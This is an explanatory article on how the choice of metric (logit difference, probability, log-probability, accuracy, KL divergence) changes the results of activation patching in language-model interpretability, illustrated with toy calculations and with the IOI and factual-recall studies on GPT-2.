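# Choosing a metric for activation patching: logit difference, probability, accuracy and KL divergence

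## What does activation patching do, and why does the result need a score?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt and saves its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, replaces one activation with the saved one, and sees how the output changes. If the output moves towards the answer to the first prompt, the replaced part carried information that the answer depends on.

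Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, cite a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and colleagues for the technique.

A language model outputs a list of tens of thousands of probabilities, so we have to choose which change in that list counts as moving "towards the answer". The options are easier to understand once we know how the model computes those probabilities.

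### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small, the model used in many of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Common names such as "Mary" take one token, while rarer words take more. "Colosseum", for example, takes four in one of the Llama models. These differences complicate patching because the two prompts should line up token by token.

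At each token position the model starts from a vector, the embedding, that represents the token and its place in the text. A stack of layers then adds to this vector. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at a single position. No component replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. As a formula:

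$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP layer. The heads within a layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so an experimenter can replace one head's output without changing the others.

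After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook Neel Nanda wrote for the interpretability library TransformerLens, runs GPT-2 small on a prompt that begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and stops just before the name of the person to whom John gives a bottle of milk. The model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%. The logit difference is 2.74, so "Mary"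 is $e^{2.74}$, or about 15.5, times as likely as "John".

### Three runs on one sentence

That prompt is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced for studying GPT-2 small. The sentence names two people, then repeats one of them as the subject of a second clause, and the model should continue with the other. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to", with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes one token to swap the two roles: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to", with the answer "John".

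Suppose the experimenter wants to test one attention head in layer 9. A denoising experiment, which patches clean activations into the corrupted run, goes like this:

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits. "John" should now beat "Mary".
3. Patched run: run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one. Everything before the patch is the same as in the corrupted run. Everything after it recomputes from the altered residual stream. Record the logits again.

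The further the output has shifted from "John" back to "Mary", the more the head contributes to telling these two prompts apart.

Noising reverses the procedure. The experimenter copies corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for patches that disrupt the right answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

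Telling these two prompts apart is only part of doing the task. Both prompts are in English, mention two people, and call for a name next. GPT-2 small does the same computation to establish those facts in both runs, so patching it from one run into the other changes nothing. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats this as the point of the method, because many mechanisms are active on any one input and a pair of nearly identical prompts cancels out all but the one under study. The experiment therefore gives no information about how the model works out that a name should come next.

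### The heads behind the IOI answer

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is responsible for some behaviour. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, and the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of them. The usual notation is "layer.head", counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Three classes of heads will come up repeatedly:

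- Name Movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the last position to the indirect object and copy that name to the output.
- Negative Name Movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to the same name but write against it, which lowers the logit of the correct answer.
- S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry information about the repeated subject to the last position, and this turns the Name Movers' attention away from the subject.

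Earlier heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Other heads, called Backup Name Movers, take over the copying when an experimenter disables the regular Name Movers.

In one patching experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the model on ordinary IOI prompts but replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads with those they produce when the two names swap roles. On average, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's fell from 3.55 to −3.16. Changing four of the 144 heads made the model favor the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one.

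### Factual recall, and two ways to corrupt a prompt

The other recurring task is factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied prompts of this type in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They corrupted each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, rather than by writing a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

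The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring only the clean residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Patching MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues argued from these results that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve the fact.

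The alternative is to replace tokens, as in the IOI example. For instance, "The Eiffel Tower is in" can become "The Colosseum is in". This takes more work because each prompt needs a partner with the same number of tokens, but unlike adding noise, it gives a definite wrong answer, "Rome", to compare with the right one, "Paris".

Noise also gives the model inputs unlike its training data, and Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disturbs the mechanism under study. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the two names' roles reversed, while noise split the attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21.

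The corruption method also changed the localisation. In factual recall, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, and the two methods disagreed on every metric Zhang and Nanda used. They recommend token replacement wherever possible, though they do not call the noise results illusory. The noise level is also a concern because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still recover the right completion with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

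The choice of which token to corrupt also affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the subject in IOI prompts, patching missed most of the three Name Movers. When they altered the two names in the first clause instead, patching found all three with nearly every combination of corruption method and metric. A comparison of metrics therefore has to keep the corruption the same, because otherwise the corruption may be causing the differences.

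### 144 patches, 144 distributions

A person can often read the result of a single patch directly. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool in which learners do this. In one example, the learner drags the layer-20 state at "Tower" onto the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's top prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

Researchers usually run more than one patch. Patching each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 144 runs and yields 144 distributions, each over about 50,000 tokens. Patching each head separately at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs for a single pair of prompts. To rank the heads by importance, the experimenter has to reduce each distribution to one number. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, lists a scalar metric among the ingredients of any patching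 experiment, along with the clean input, the corrupted input and the site to patch.

Reducing a distribution to one number discards most of the information in it, and it is not obvious what to keep. In the bottle-of-milk example, the most likely next word is "Mary", followed by "the", "John", "them" and "his". Suppose patching a head makes "Mary" more probable in the corrupted run. If the added probability came from "John", the head probably helps to pick out the indirect object. If both names gained probability at the expense of "the" and "them", the head has more to do with whether a name comes next at all. A score that tracks only the probability of "Mary" cannot distinguish these cases.

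Even with no patch, the choice of score changes how good the model looks. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gives it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%. The prompts were not identical, but the most likely reason for the gap between 99.3% and 80% is that, to count as correct, the right name had to beat every other token in the newer paper but only the other name in the older one.

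The sweep in the TransformerLens notebook shows what a good ranking looks like. It uses eight prompts and scores each patch by the difference between the two names' logits, which averages 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted ones. The averages are symmetric because each prompt also serves as the corrupted version of its partner. The heads that stand out include 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 in the early layers, the four S-Inhibition heads in the middle, and 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 near the end. This single quick sweep recovered a fair outline of the published circuit but missed the Backup Name Movers.

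### Searching for a circuit and testing one

Heimersheim and Nanda call a sweep like this exploratory patching. The experimenter patches components one at a time, without a firm hypothesis, to see which might belong to a circuit. Most components contribute a little and few are decisive, so the results depend heavily on how the metric scores partial effects. If it barely responds to a moderate effect, the experimenter will miss a component that belongs to the circuit and may never look at it again.

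Confirmatory patching tests a proposed circuit by patching everything outside it at once and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did a version of this for IOI. They replaced the activations outside their circuit with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda think the metric matters less here, because the question is closer to yes or no and all reasonable metrics should agree.

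That is more true of whether a circuit can do the task than of whether it is missing anything. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out the Negative and Backup Name Movers, and it matched the full model's average about as well as the 26-head circuit did. Its gaps showed up only when they disabled more heads in both the circuit and the full model and compared the two again.

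## How are the main scores defined, and what do they say about the same patch?

This example uses invented logits for a model with only four tokens in its vocabulary, so the scores can be calculated by hand. The tokens are "Mary", "John", "the" and "it". The correct answer to the clean prompt is "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps the two names, and the patch puts one component's clean activation into the corrupted run.

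| | Mary | John | the | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logits | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted logits | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Patched logits | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean probabilities | 0.831 | 0.041 | 0.112 | 0.015 |
| Corrupted probabilities | 0.041 | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.015 |
| Patched probabilities | 0.206 | 0.560 | 0.206 | 0.028 |

The patch raises the logit of "Mary" by 1, lowers that of "John" by 1, and leaves the other two unchanged. The patched probabilities are the exponentials of the four logits (7.39, 20.09, 7.39 and 1), each divided by their sum, 35.86. The probability of "the" nearly doubles, although its logit doesn't change, because the softmax denominator shrinks from 65.71 to 35.86. "John" made up most of that denominator in the corrupted run, so lowering its logit shrinks the total.

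For any score $M$, the patching effect in a denoising experiment, and its normalised version, are

$$E = M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A normalised effect of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean value. If lower values of a score are better, as with KL divergence, the first formula needs its sign flipped, but the second doesn't because its signs cancel. A noising experiment starts from the clean run, so $M_{\text{clean}}$ replaces $M_{\text{corrupted}}$ in the first formula and a damaging patch has a negative effect.

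Zhang and Nanda normalise only the logit difference and leave probability and KL divergence in their raw units. The calculations below normalise all the scores to make them comparable, although the division makes the results unstable when the clean and corrupted runs score nearly the same.

### One logit on its own

The simplest score is the logit of the right answer, $z_r$, which can be any real number. For "Mary", it is 1 in the corrupted run, 2 in the patched run and 4 in the clean run, so the effect is 1 and the normalised effect is 1/3.

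The weakness of this score is that logits have no fixed zero: as noted earlier, adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a constant $c$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{z_t + c}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_t}}{e^c \sum_u e^{z_u}} = p(t)$$

The factor $e^c$ cancels. Suppose the patch had also added 1 to all four logits, making them 3, 4, 3 and 1. The model's predictions would be identical to those in the table, but the effect measured by the "Mary" logit would be 2 instead of 1, and the normalised effect would be 0.67 instead of 0.33.

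Heimersheim and Nanda call the lone logit "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason, but report that it tends to work in practice. Shifting the logits so that they average zero helps, and TransformerLens does this by default. In the example, the logits average 1.75 in all three runs, so centring them would remove the spurious extra 1 and return the normalised effect to 0.33. The centred score measures how far the logit for "Mary" is above the average token's logit. In GPT-2 small, that average covers the whole vocabulary, nearly all of which is irrelevant to the sentence.

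### Logit difference and log-probability

The logit difference compares the right answer $r$ with one chosen wrong answer $r'$:

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_r - z_{r'}$$

The logit difference can be any real number, and it is positive when the model finds the right answer more likely than the wrong one. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it. The three runs score 3, −3 and −1, so the effect is 2 out of a possible 6, again 0.33. "John" was $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as "Mary" before the patch and is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely after it.

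The other tokens don't affect this score. If the patch had also raised the logit of "the" from 2 to 10, the logit difference would still be −1, even though the model would almost always output "the" and the probability of "Mary" would be about 0.0003.

The two answers can also be classes instead of words. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the normalised formula to small transformers that classify elliptic curves as "rank 0" or "rank 1". Nanda suggests comparing the right answer with a "basket" of similar tokens, for example "Paris" with the first tokens of the other European capitals. The metric is then the right answer's logit minus either the average of the basket's logits or the logarithm of their summed exponentials. The second version equals the log-odds of the right answer against the whole basket, so the more likely tokens in the basket count for more.

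For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. Its stated reason is that some components help by lowering the wrong options' logits, which the right option's logit alone would not show.

Log-probability takes every token in the vocabulary into account:

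$$\log p(r) = z_r - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Log probability ranges from minus infinity to 0 and is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by $e$, about 2.72. The log probability of "Mary" is −0.19 in the clean run, −3.19 in the corrupted run and −1.58 in the patched run. The patch recovers 1.61 of the 3.00 nats lost in the corrupted run, an effect of 0.54.

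So a patch that recovers a third of the logit difference recovers more than half of the log-probability. Of the 1.61 nats gained, 1 comes from the rise in the logit of "Mary". The other 0.61 comes from the formula's denominator, whose logarithm fell from 4.19 to 3.58 because the logit of "John" fell by 1. The denominator would have fallen even if the patch had only suppressed "John". Its fall also raised the log-probabilities of "the" and "it" by the same 0.61 nats.

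The denominator is the same for every token in a given run, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\log p(r) - \log p(r') = \left(z_r - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}\right) - \left(z_{r'} - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}\right) = z_r - z_{r'}$$

In the patched run, "Mary" has a log-probability of −1.58 and "John" −0.58, so the difference is −1, as before. "Logprob difference" and "logit difference" are therefore two names for the same score, but the log-probability of one answer is a separate score, as the 0.54 shows.

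Log-probability is the natural choice when no particular wrong answer stands out. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list the logit difference as the score for IOI, but negative log-probability for induction. In the induction task, the model has to complete a repeated string, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with "ley".

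The score also extends to answers of several tokens if we average the tokens' log-probabilities. Nanda warns that this "can get pretty thorny", because once the prompt contains the first token of a name like "Neel", the model can often predict the second from spelling alone, even if it never determined whose name belongs there.

### Probability, for one answer or a set of them

The probability of the right answer, $p(r)$, runs from 0 to 1. The patch raises it for "Mary" from 0.041 to 0.206, compared with 0.831 in the clean run. That increase is 16.5 percentage points of the 79-point gap to the clean run, a normalised effect of 0.21.

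Log-probability and probability rank any two outputs in the same order, because one is the logarithm of the other, but they measure the size of a change differently. The patch multiplied the probability of "Mary" by five, which is a large increase in nats but a modest one in percentage points because the starting probability was so low. Near the top of the range, both scores saturate, meaning they hardly change even when the logits still do.

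Unlike the logit difference, the probability of the right name also depends on the logits of tokens other than the two names. Wang and colleagues give an example that involves no patching. Adding a sentence that mentions the subject once more barely changed GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI prompts, from 3.55 to 3.64, but raised the average probability of the right name from 49% to 59%. The wrong name had very little probability to begin with, so most of the ten-point gain probably came from tokens other than the two names.

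An experimenter can also subtract the wrong answer's probability from the right one's. In the toy example, $p(\text{Mary}) - p(\text{John})$ is 0.79, −0.79 and −0.35 in the three runs, which gives a normalised effect of 0.28. This score differs from the logit difference because subtracting two probabilities does not cancel the softmax denominator. Experimenters mainly use the probability difference for tasks with many right answers.

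The best-known of these is the greater-than task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is right. With $YY$ as the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ as the probability of the ending $y$, they defined

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

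The score ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. The score was still 72.7% when the proposed circuit received the normal prompts and the rest of the model received prompts with a start year ending in 01. Swapping the two sets of prompts lowered it to −36.6%, which means the model now favored impossible years.

A model that always output "99" would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year. To detect this, Hanna and colleagues added a second score, cutoff sharpness, which compares the endings on either side of the start year and is defined as $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$. The circuit scored higher than the full model on cutoff sharpness (8% against 6%), even though it scored lower on probability difference.

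A variant in *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) keeps only the first sum, the total probability of valid years. This sum doesn't determine the probability difference when the model puts some probability on tokens that are not years. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) points out that this does happen. Suppose a model gives 80% to valid years. The probability difference is 60% if the remaining 20% is on invalid years and 80% if it is on ordinary words, but the first sum is 80% in both cases.

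### Accuracy, rank and flips

Accuracy is the fraction of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit, so on a single prompt it is either 1 or 0. In the example, it is 1 for the clean run and 0 for both the corrupted and patched runs, because "John" is still the top token after patching. The effect is therefore 0. On a single prompt, the effect can only be −1, 0 or 1.

Rank is the answer's position when the tokens are sorted by logit. "Mary" moves from third place to a tie for second, so rank shows some progress that accuracy doesn't show. The change in rank would have been the same if "Mary" had reached 2.9. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither rank nor accuracy, since the order stays the same.

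Both scores also depend on which alternatives the correct answer is compared with, as with the two accuracy figures for GPT-2 small on IOI. In the persona paper, the only alternatives are the other multiple-choice options. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), a study of small transformers that do addition, uses a related score called the flip rate, which is the share of input pairs for which a patch changes the predicted token. The flip rate is 0 in the toy example. If the patch had made "the" the top token, the flip rate would have been 1, but accuracy would still have been 0. A high flip rate therefore shows that the component affects the prediction, but not whether it carries the right answer.

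Accuracy is coarse even without patching. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ran the greater-than task on three models with about a billion active parameters each. All three had 99.6% top-token accuracy, but their logit differences between years above and below the start year were 4.3, 5.0 and 4.8. For two greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery* reports correct-guess rates of 98.9% and 98.1%, but probability differences of only 0.768 and 0.761.

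### KL divergence from the clean run

The last of the common scores does not single out any answer. It measures how far the output distribution $P$ lies from the clean run's distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

KL divergence is also measured in nats. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value.

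The corrupted run's KL divergence from the clean run is 2.37 nats. For the patched run, the four terms of the sum are 1.16 for "Mary", −0.11 for "John", −0.07 for "the" and −0.01 for "it", which add up to 0.97. Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot. The patch reduced the divergence by 1.40 nats, a fraction of 0.59 of the original 2.37.

That is close to the 0.54 for log-probability because each term is weighted by the token's clean probability, which is 83% for "Mary". If the clean run had spread its probability over many tokens, the two scores could have differed much more. Conmy and colleagues use the same formula, averaged over prompts, to compare a full model with a candidate circuit. They point out that the formula doesn't require labels for right and wrong answers.

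Other distances between distributions would also work. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares the outputs of one model under two software implementations, reports both KL divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. On the toy patch, total variation is 0.21, the same as the drop in the probability of "Mary" from the clean run, because "Mary" is the only token whose probability falls.

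### The same patch, scored seven ways

| Score | Range | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Effect | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | any number | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Logit difference | any number | 3 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Log-probability | 0 or less | −0.19 | −3.19 | −1.58 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| Probability | 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Probability difference | −1 to 1 | 0.79 | −0.79 | −0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
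| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0 or more | 0 | 2.37 | 0.97 | 1.40 | 0.59 |

One paper could correctly report that this component recovers 59% of the model's behaviour and another that it recovers none, so a recovery percentage means little until the reader knows which score it refers to. The first two rows agree partly by luck, because the patch moved the two names by equal amounts in opposite directions and the corrupted run was an exact mirror image of the clean one. If the patch had left "Mary" at 1 and lowered "John" to 2, the score based on logit difference would still be 0.33, but the score based on the logit of "Mary" would be 0.

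### Scores taken from inside the model

All the scores so far come from the final output. The patching effect is defined just as well for a number computed partway through the model, and three kinds are common:

- The attention that a head pays from one position to another, which lies between 0 and 1.
- The activation of a single neuron, whose typical range depends on the model.
- The projection of an activation $h$ onto a direction $w$, written $w \cdot h$. The direction may come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off the activations. It may also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once.

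These scores are most useful when the experimenter knows that a component matters and wants to find out what controls it. In the IOI circuit, the Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the next step is to explain what directs their attention. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from the S-Inhibition heads into the Name Movers and measured attention as well as logit difference. Attention moved from the indirect object to the first mention of the subject. This shift showed how the patch made the answer worse, which the logit difference alone could not have shown.

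Zhang and Nanda used the same quantity to explain a puzzling result. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping names, restoring the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference (a normalised effect of 1.04, slightly more than full recovery). When they corrupted it with noise, the same patch recovered only 0.49. After the patch, the Name Movers' attention pattern was nearly normal in the prompts with swapped names but still disturbed in those with noise.

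An internal score also limits the search to earlier components, since a patch in layer 10 cannot change the attention of a head in layer 9. Nanda expects this to matter most in models with a hundred layers or more, where it is hard to follow a circuit all the way from the input to the logits. Researchers can instead work out a feature near the end, use it as the score, and patch further back from there. One score Nanda suggests is the prefix-matching score of an induction head, a head that continues repeated text. This score is the head's average attention to the appropriate earlier token when the input is a repeated random sequence.

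*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does something similar with SAE features in a model that handles images and text. It projects a layer's activations onto a feature's direction and uses gradients to estimate how much each attention head contributes to the projection. For queries about one thing being "on top of" another, a top-ranked head attended to the relevant parts of the image, while the bottom-ranked heads did not.

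Scoring a patch by an internal quantity requires a separate test of how that quantity affects the output. For the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues found that the more attention a head paid to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. But the same increase in attention to "Mary" would get the same score in head 9.9, a Name Mover, as in head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, although it helps the right answer in 9.9 and hurts it in 10.7.

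## Why do probability and accuracy miss some effects and exaggerate others?

A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" might raise the probability of "Mary" by 4 percentage points or by 46, and it might change accuracy from 0 to 1 or leave it unchanged. The patch is equally strong in every case, but its effect on probability and accuracy depends on the logit difference before the patch, which in turn depends on the prompt, the corruption and any other patches already in place.

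### The slope of the probability curve

Let $z$ be the logit of the right answer, and let $R$ be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, which we hold fixed. The probability of the right answer is then

$$p = \frac{e^z}{e^z + R}$$

and the quotient rule gives its slope:

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^z(e^z + R) - e^z e^z}{(e^z + R)^2} = \frac{e^z}{e^z + R} \cdot \frac{R}{e^z + R} = p(1-p)$$

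The probability changes fastest with the logit at $p = 0.5$, where the slope is 0.25. The slope is just under 0.05 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$, and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ or $0.99$. A small change in the logit therefore moves the probability about 25 times as far at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the logit difference alone would determine the probability, as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$. The table shows the effect of increasing the logit difference by 2 from three starting points.

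| Logit difference | Probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 0.7% to 4.7% | 4.1 points | 1.96 nats | 0 |
| −1 to +1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46.2 points | 1.00 nats | 1 |
| +3 to +5 | 95.3% to 99.3% | 4.1 points | 0.04 nats | 0 |

With a full vocabulary, the curve has the same shape, but its horizontal axis is the log-odds of "Mary" against all other tokens combined. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to one logit, which can raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. By the formula, the increase is 1 point if the answer starts at 0.16% and about 40 points if it starts at 14%.

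The flat stretch at the bottom of the curve produces a floor effect, and the flat stretch at the top produces a ceiling effect. Denoising usually starts near the floor, because a good corruption leaves the right answer with little probability. Noising starts from the clean run, so it starts near the ceiling if the model is confident. GPT-2 small gives the right answer an average probability of only about 48% on clean IOI prompts, so noising experiments on that task start near the steepest part of the curve. The flat stretches also cause problems for methods that estimate patching effects from gradients.

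Changes in the other tokens' logits also affect $p$. The slope of $p$ with respect to the logit of another token $u$ is $-p \cdot p(u)$. In the corrupted run of the four-token example, "Mary" had a probability of 0.041 and "John" 0.831, which gives slopes of 0.039 for the logit of "Mary" and −0.034 for that of "John". A component that lowers the logit of "John" therefore raises $p$ nearly as much as one that raises the logit of "Mary" by the same small amount.

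### Why log-probability only saturates at the top

By the chain rule, the slope of log-probability is the slope of probability divided by $p$:

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p$$

When the right answer is unlikely, this slope is close to 1, so log-probability moves almost one for one with the logit. The slope falls to 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.05 at $p = 0.95$. Log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, which is why the first row of the table shows a gain of nearly 2 nats and the last row shows almost none.

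Log-probability is a much safer score than probability for denoising, but it is less safe for noising a confident model. If the clean run gives the right answer 99% probability, a patch that lowers that answer's logit by 2 reduces its log-probability by only 0.06 nats, compared with 1.9 nats if the answer had started at 10%.

Heimersheim and Nanda place saturation a little earlier, when the right answer becomes the model's top guess. This is true if the top guess has most of the probability. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the top guess may have a probability of only 10%, and log-probability then still rises with the right answer's logit at 90% of its maximum rate.

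### Sharp peaks from moderate differences

When the probability is near zero, it grows almost exponentially with the logit. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −5 and three heads, patched one at a time, raise it by 1, 2 and 4. In the two-token case, they raise the probability by 1.1, 4.1 and 26.2 percentage points. The strongest head has four times the logit effect of the weakest but 23 times the probability effect. On a heat map of all 144 heads, the strongest would be a single bright square and the weakest would look like background.

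The curve is symmetric, so noising from +5 gives the same three numbers with a minus sign. Heimersheim and Nanda call such plots "overly sharp". The numbers in them are correct, and someone who only wants to know which single patch changes the output probability most can use them. But the same sweep, plotted in logits, would show three contributors of the same order of magnitude, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the probability plot that the behaviour is localised in one place.

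Probability also distorts comparisons between single and joint patches. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, independently of each other. If the logit difference starts at −5, patching either head alone raises the probability by 4.1 percentage points, but patching both raises it by 26.2, so the heads appear to reinforce each other. If it starts at −1, either patch alone raises the probability by 46.2 points and both together raise it by 68.4, so the heads appear redundant. In both cases, the joint effect on the logit difference is 4, the sum of the individual effects.

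In their work on factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint patch's peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a computation that none performs alone, or that patching them together keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them. The curvature of probability as a function of the logits could produce part of this gap even if the layers acted independently. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across all the settings they tested, including those that used logit difference.

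### The Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate these differences with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They use the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plot four scores for "Paris" at each layer.

| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rank | Jumps around layer 15, where "Paris" moves into second and then first place, and hardly reacts to anything else |
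| Logit difference | Rises modestly around layer 17 |
| Probability | Jumps around layer 17 and is flat after layer 18 |
| Log-probability | Flattens after layer 17 |

On its own, the rank plot suggests that the decisive step is at layer 15, while the probability plot suggests layer 17. The logit difference doesn't make either layer stand out as much. Rank jumps at layer 15 because the logit for "Paris" passes those of the last tokens ranked above it, and probability jumps at layer 17 because the logits are crossing the range where probability changes fastest.

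In the same plot, "Paris" became the top-ranked answer around layer 15, but its log-probability did not flatten until after layer 17. This fits the slope of $1 - p$, which depends on the answer's probability, not its rank. The example covers only one prompt in one model, so it shows how the scores can diverge but not how often they do.

### How the floor hides harmful heads

The floor is the biggest problem for negative components, which push the model away from the right answer. GPT-2 small has two well-known ones on the IOI task, the Negative Name Movers 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda tested whether they could detect these heads with different metrics in a denoising sweep over 500 prompts. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name, and they counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect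 across all heads.

A Negative Name Mover lowers the logit of "Mary" in the clean run and the logit of "John" in the corrupted run, where the names have swapped roles. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run therefore lowers the logit of "Mary" and stops suppressing "John", so the head should get a clearly negative score. Both Negative Name Movers got one when the metric was logit difference.

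With probability, head 11.10 went undetected. The corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. A patch can't push a probability below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the cut-off for negative heads at

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

Head 11.10 scored −0.022, well inside the cut-off.

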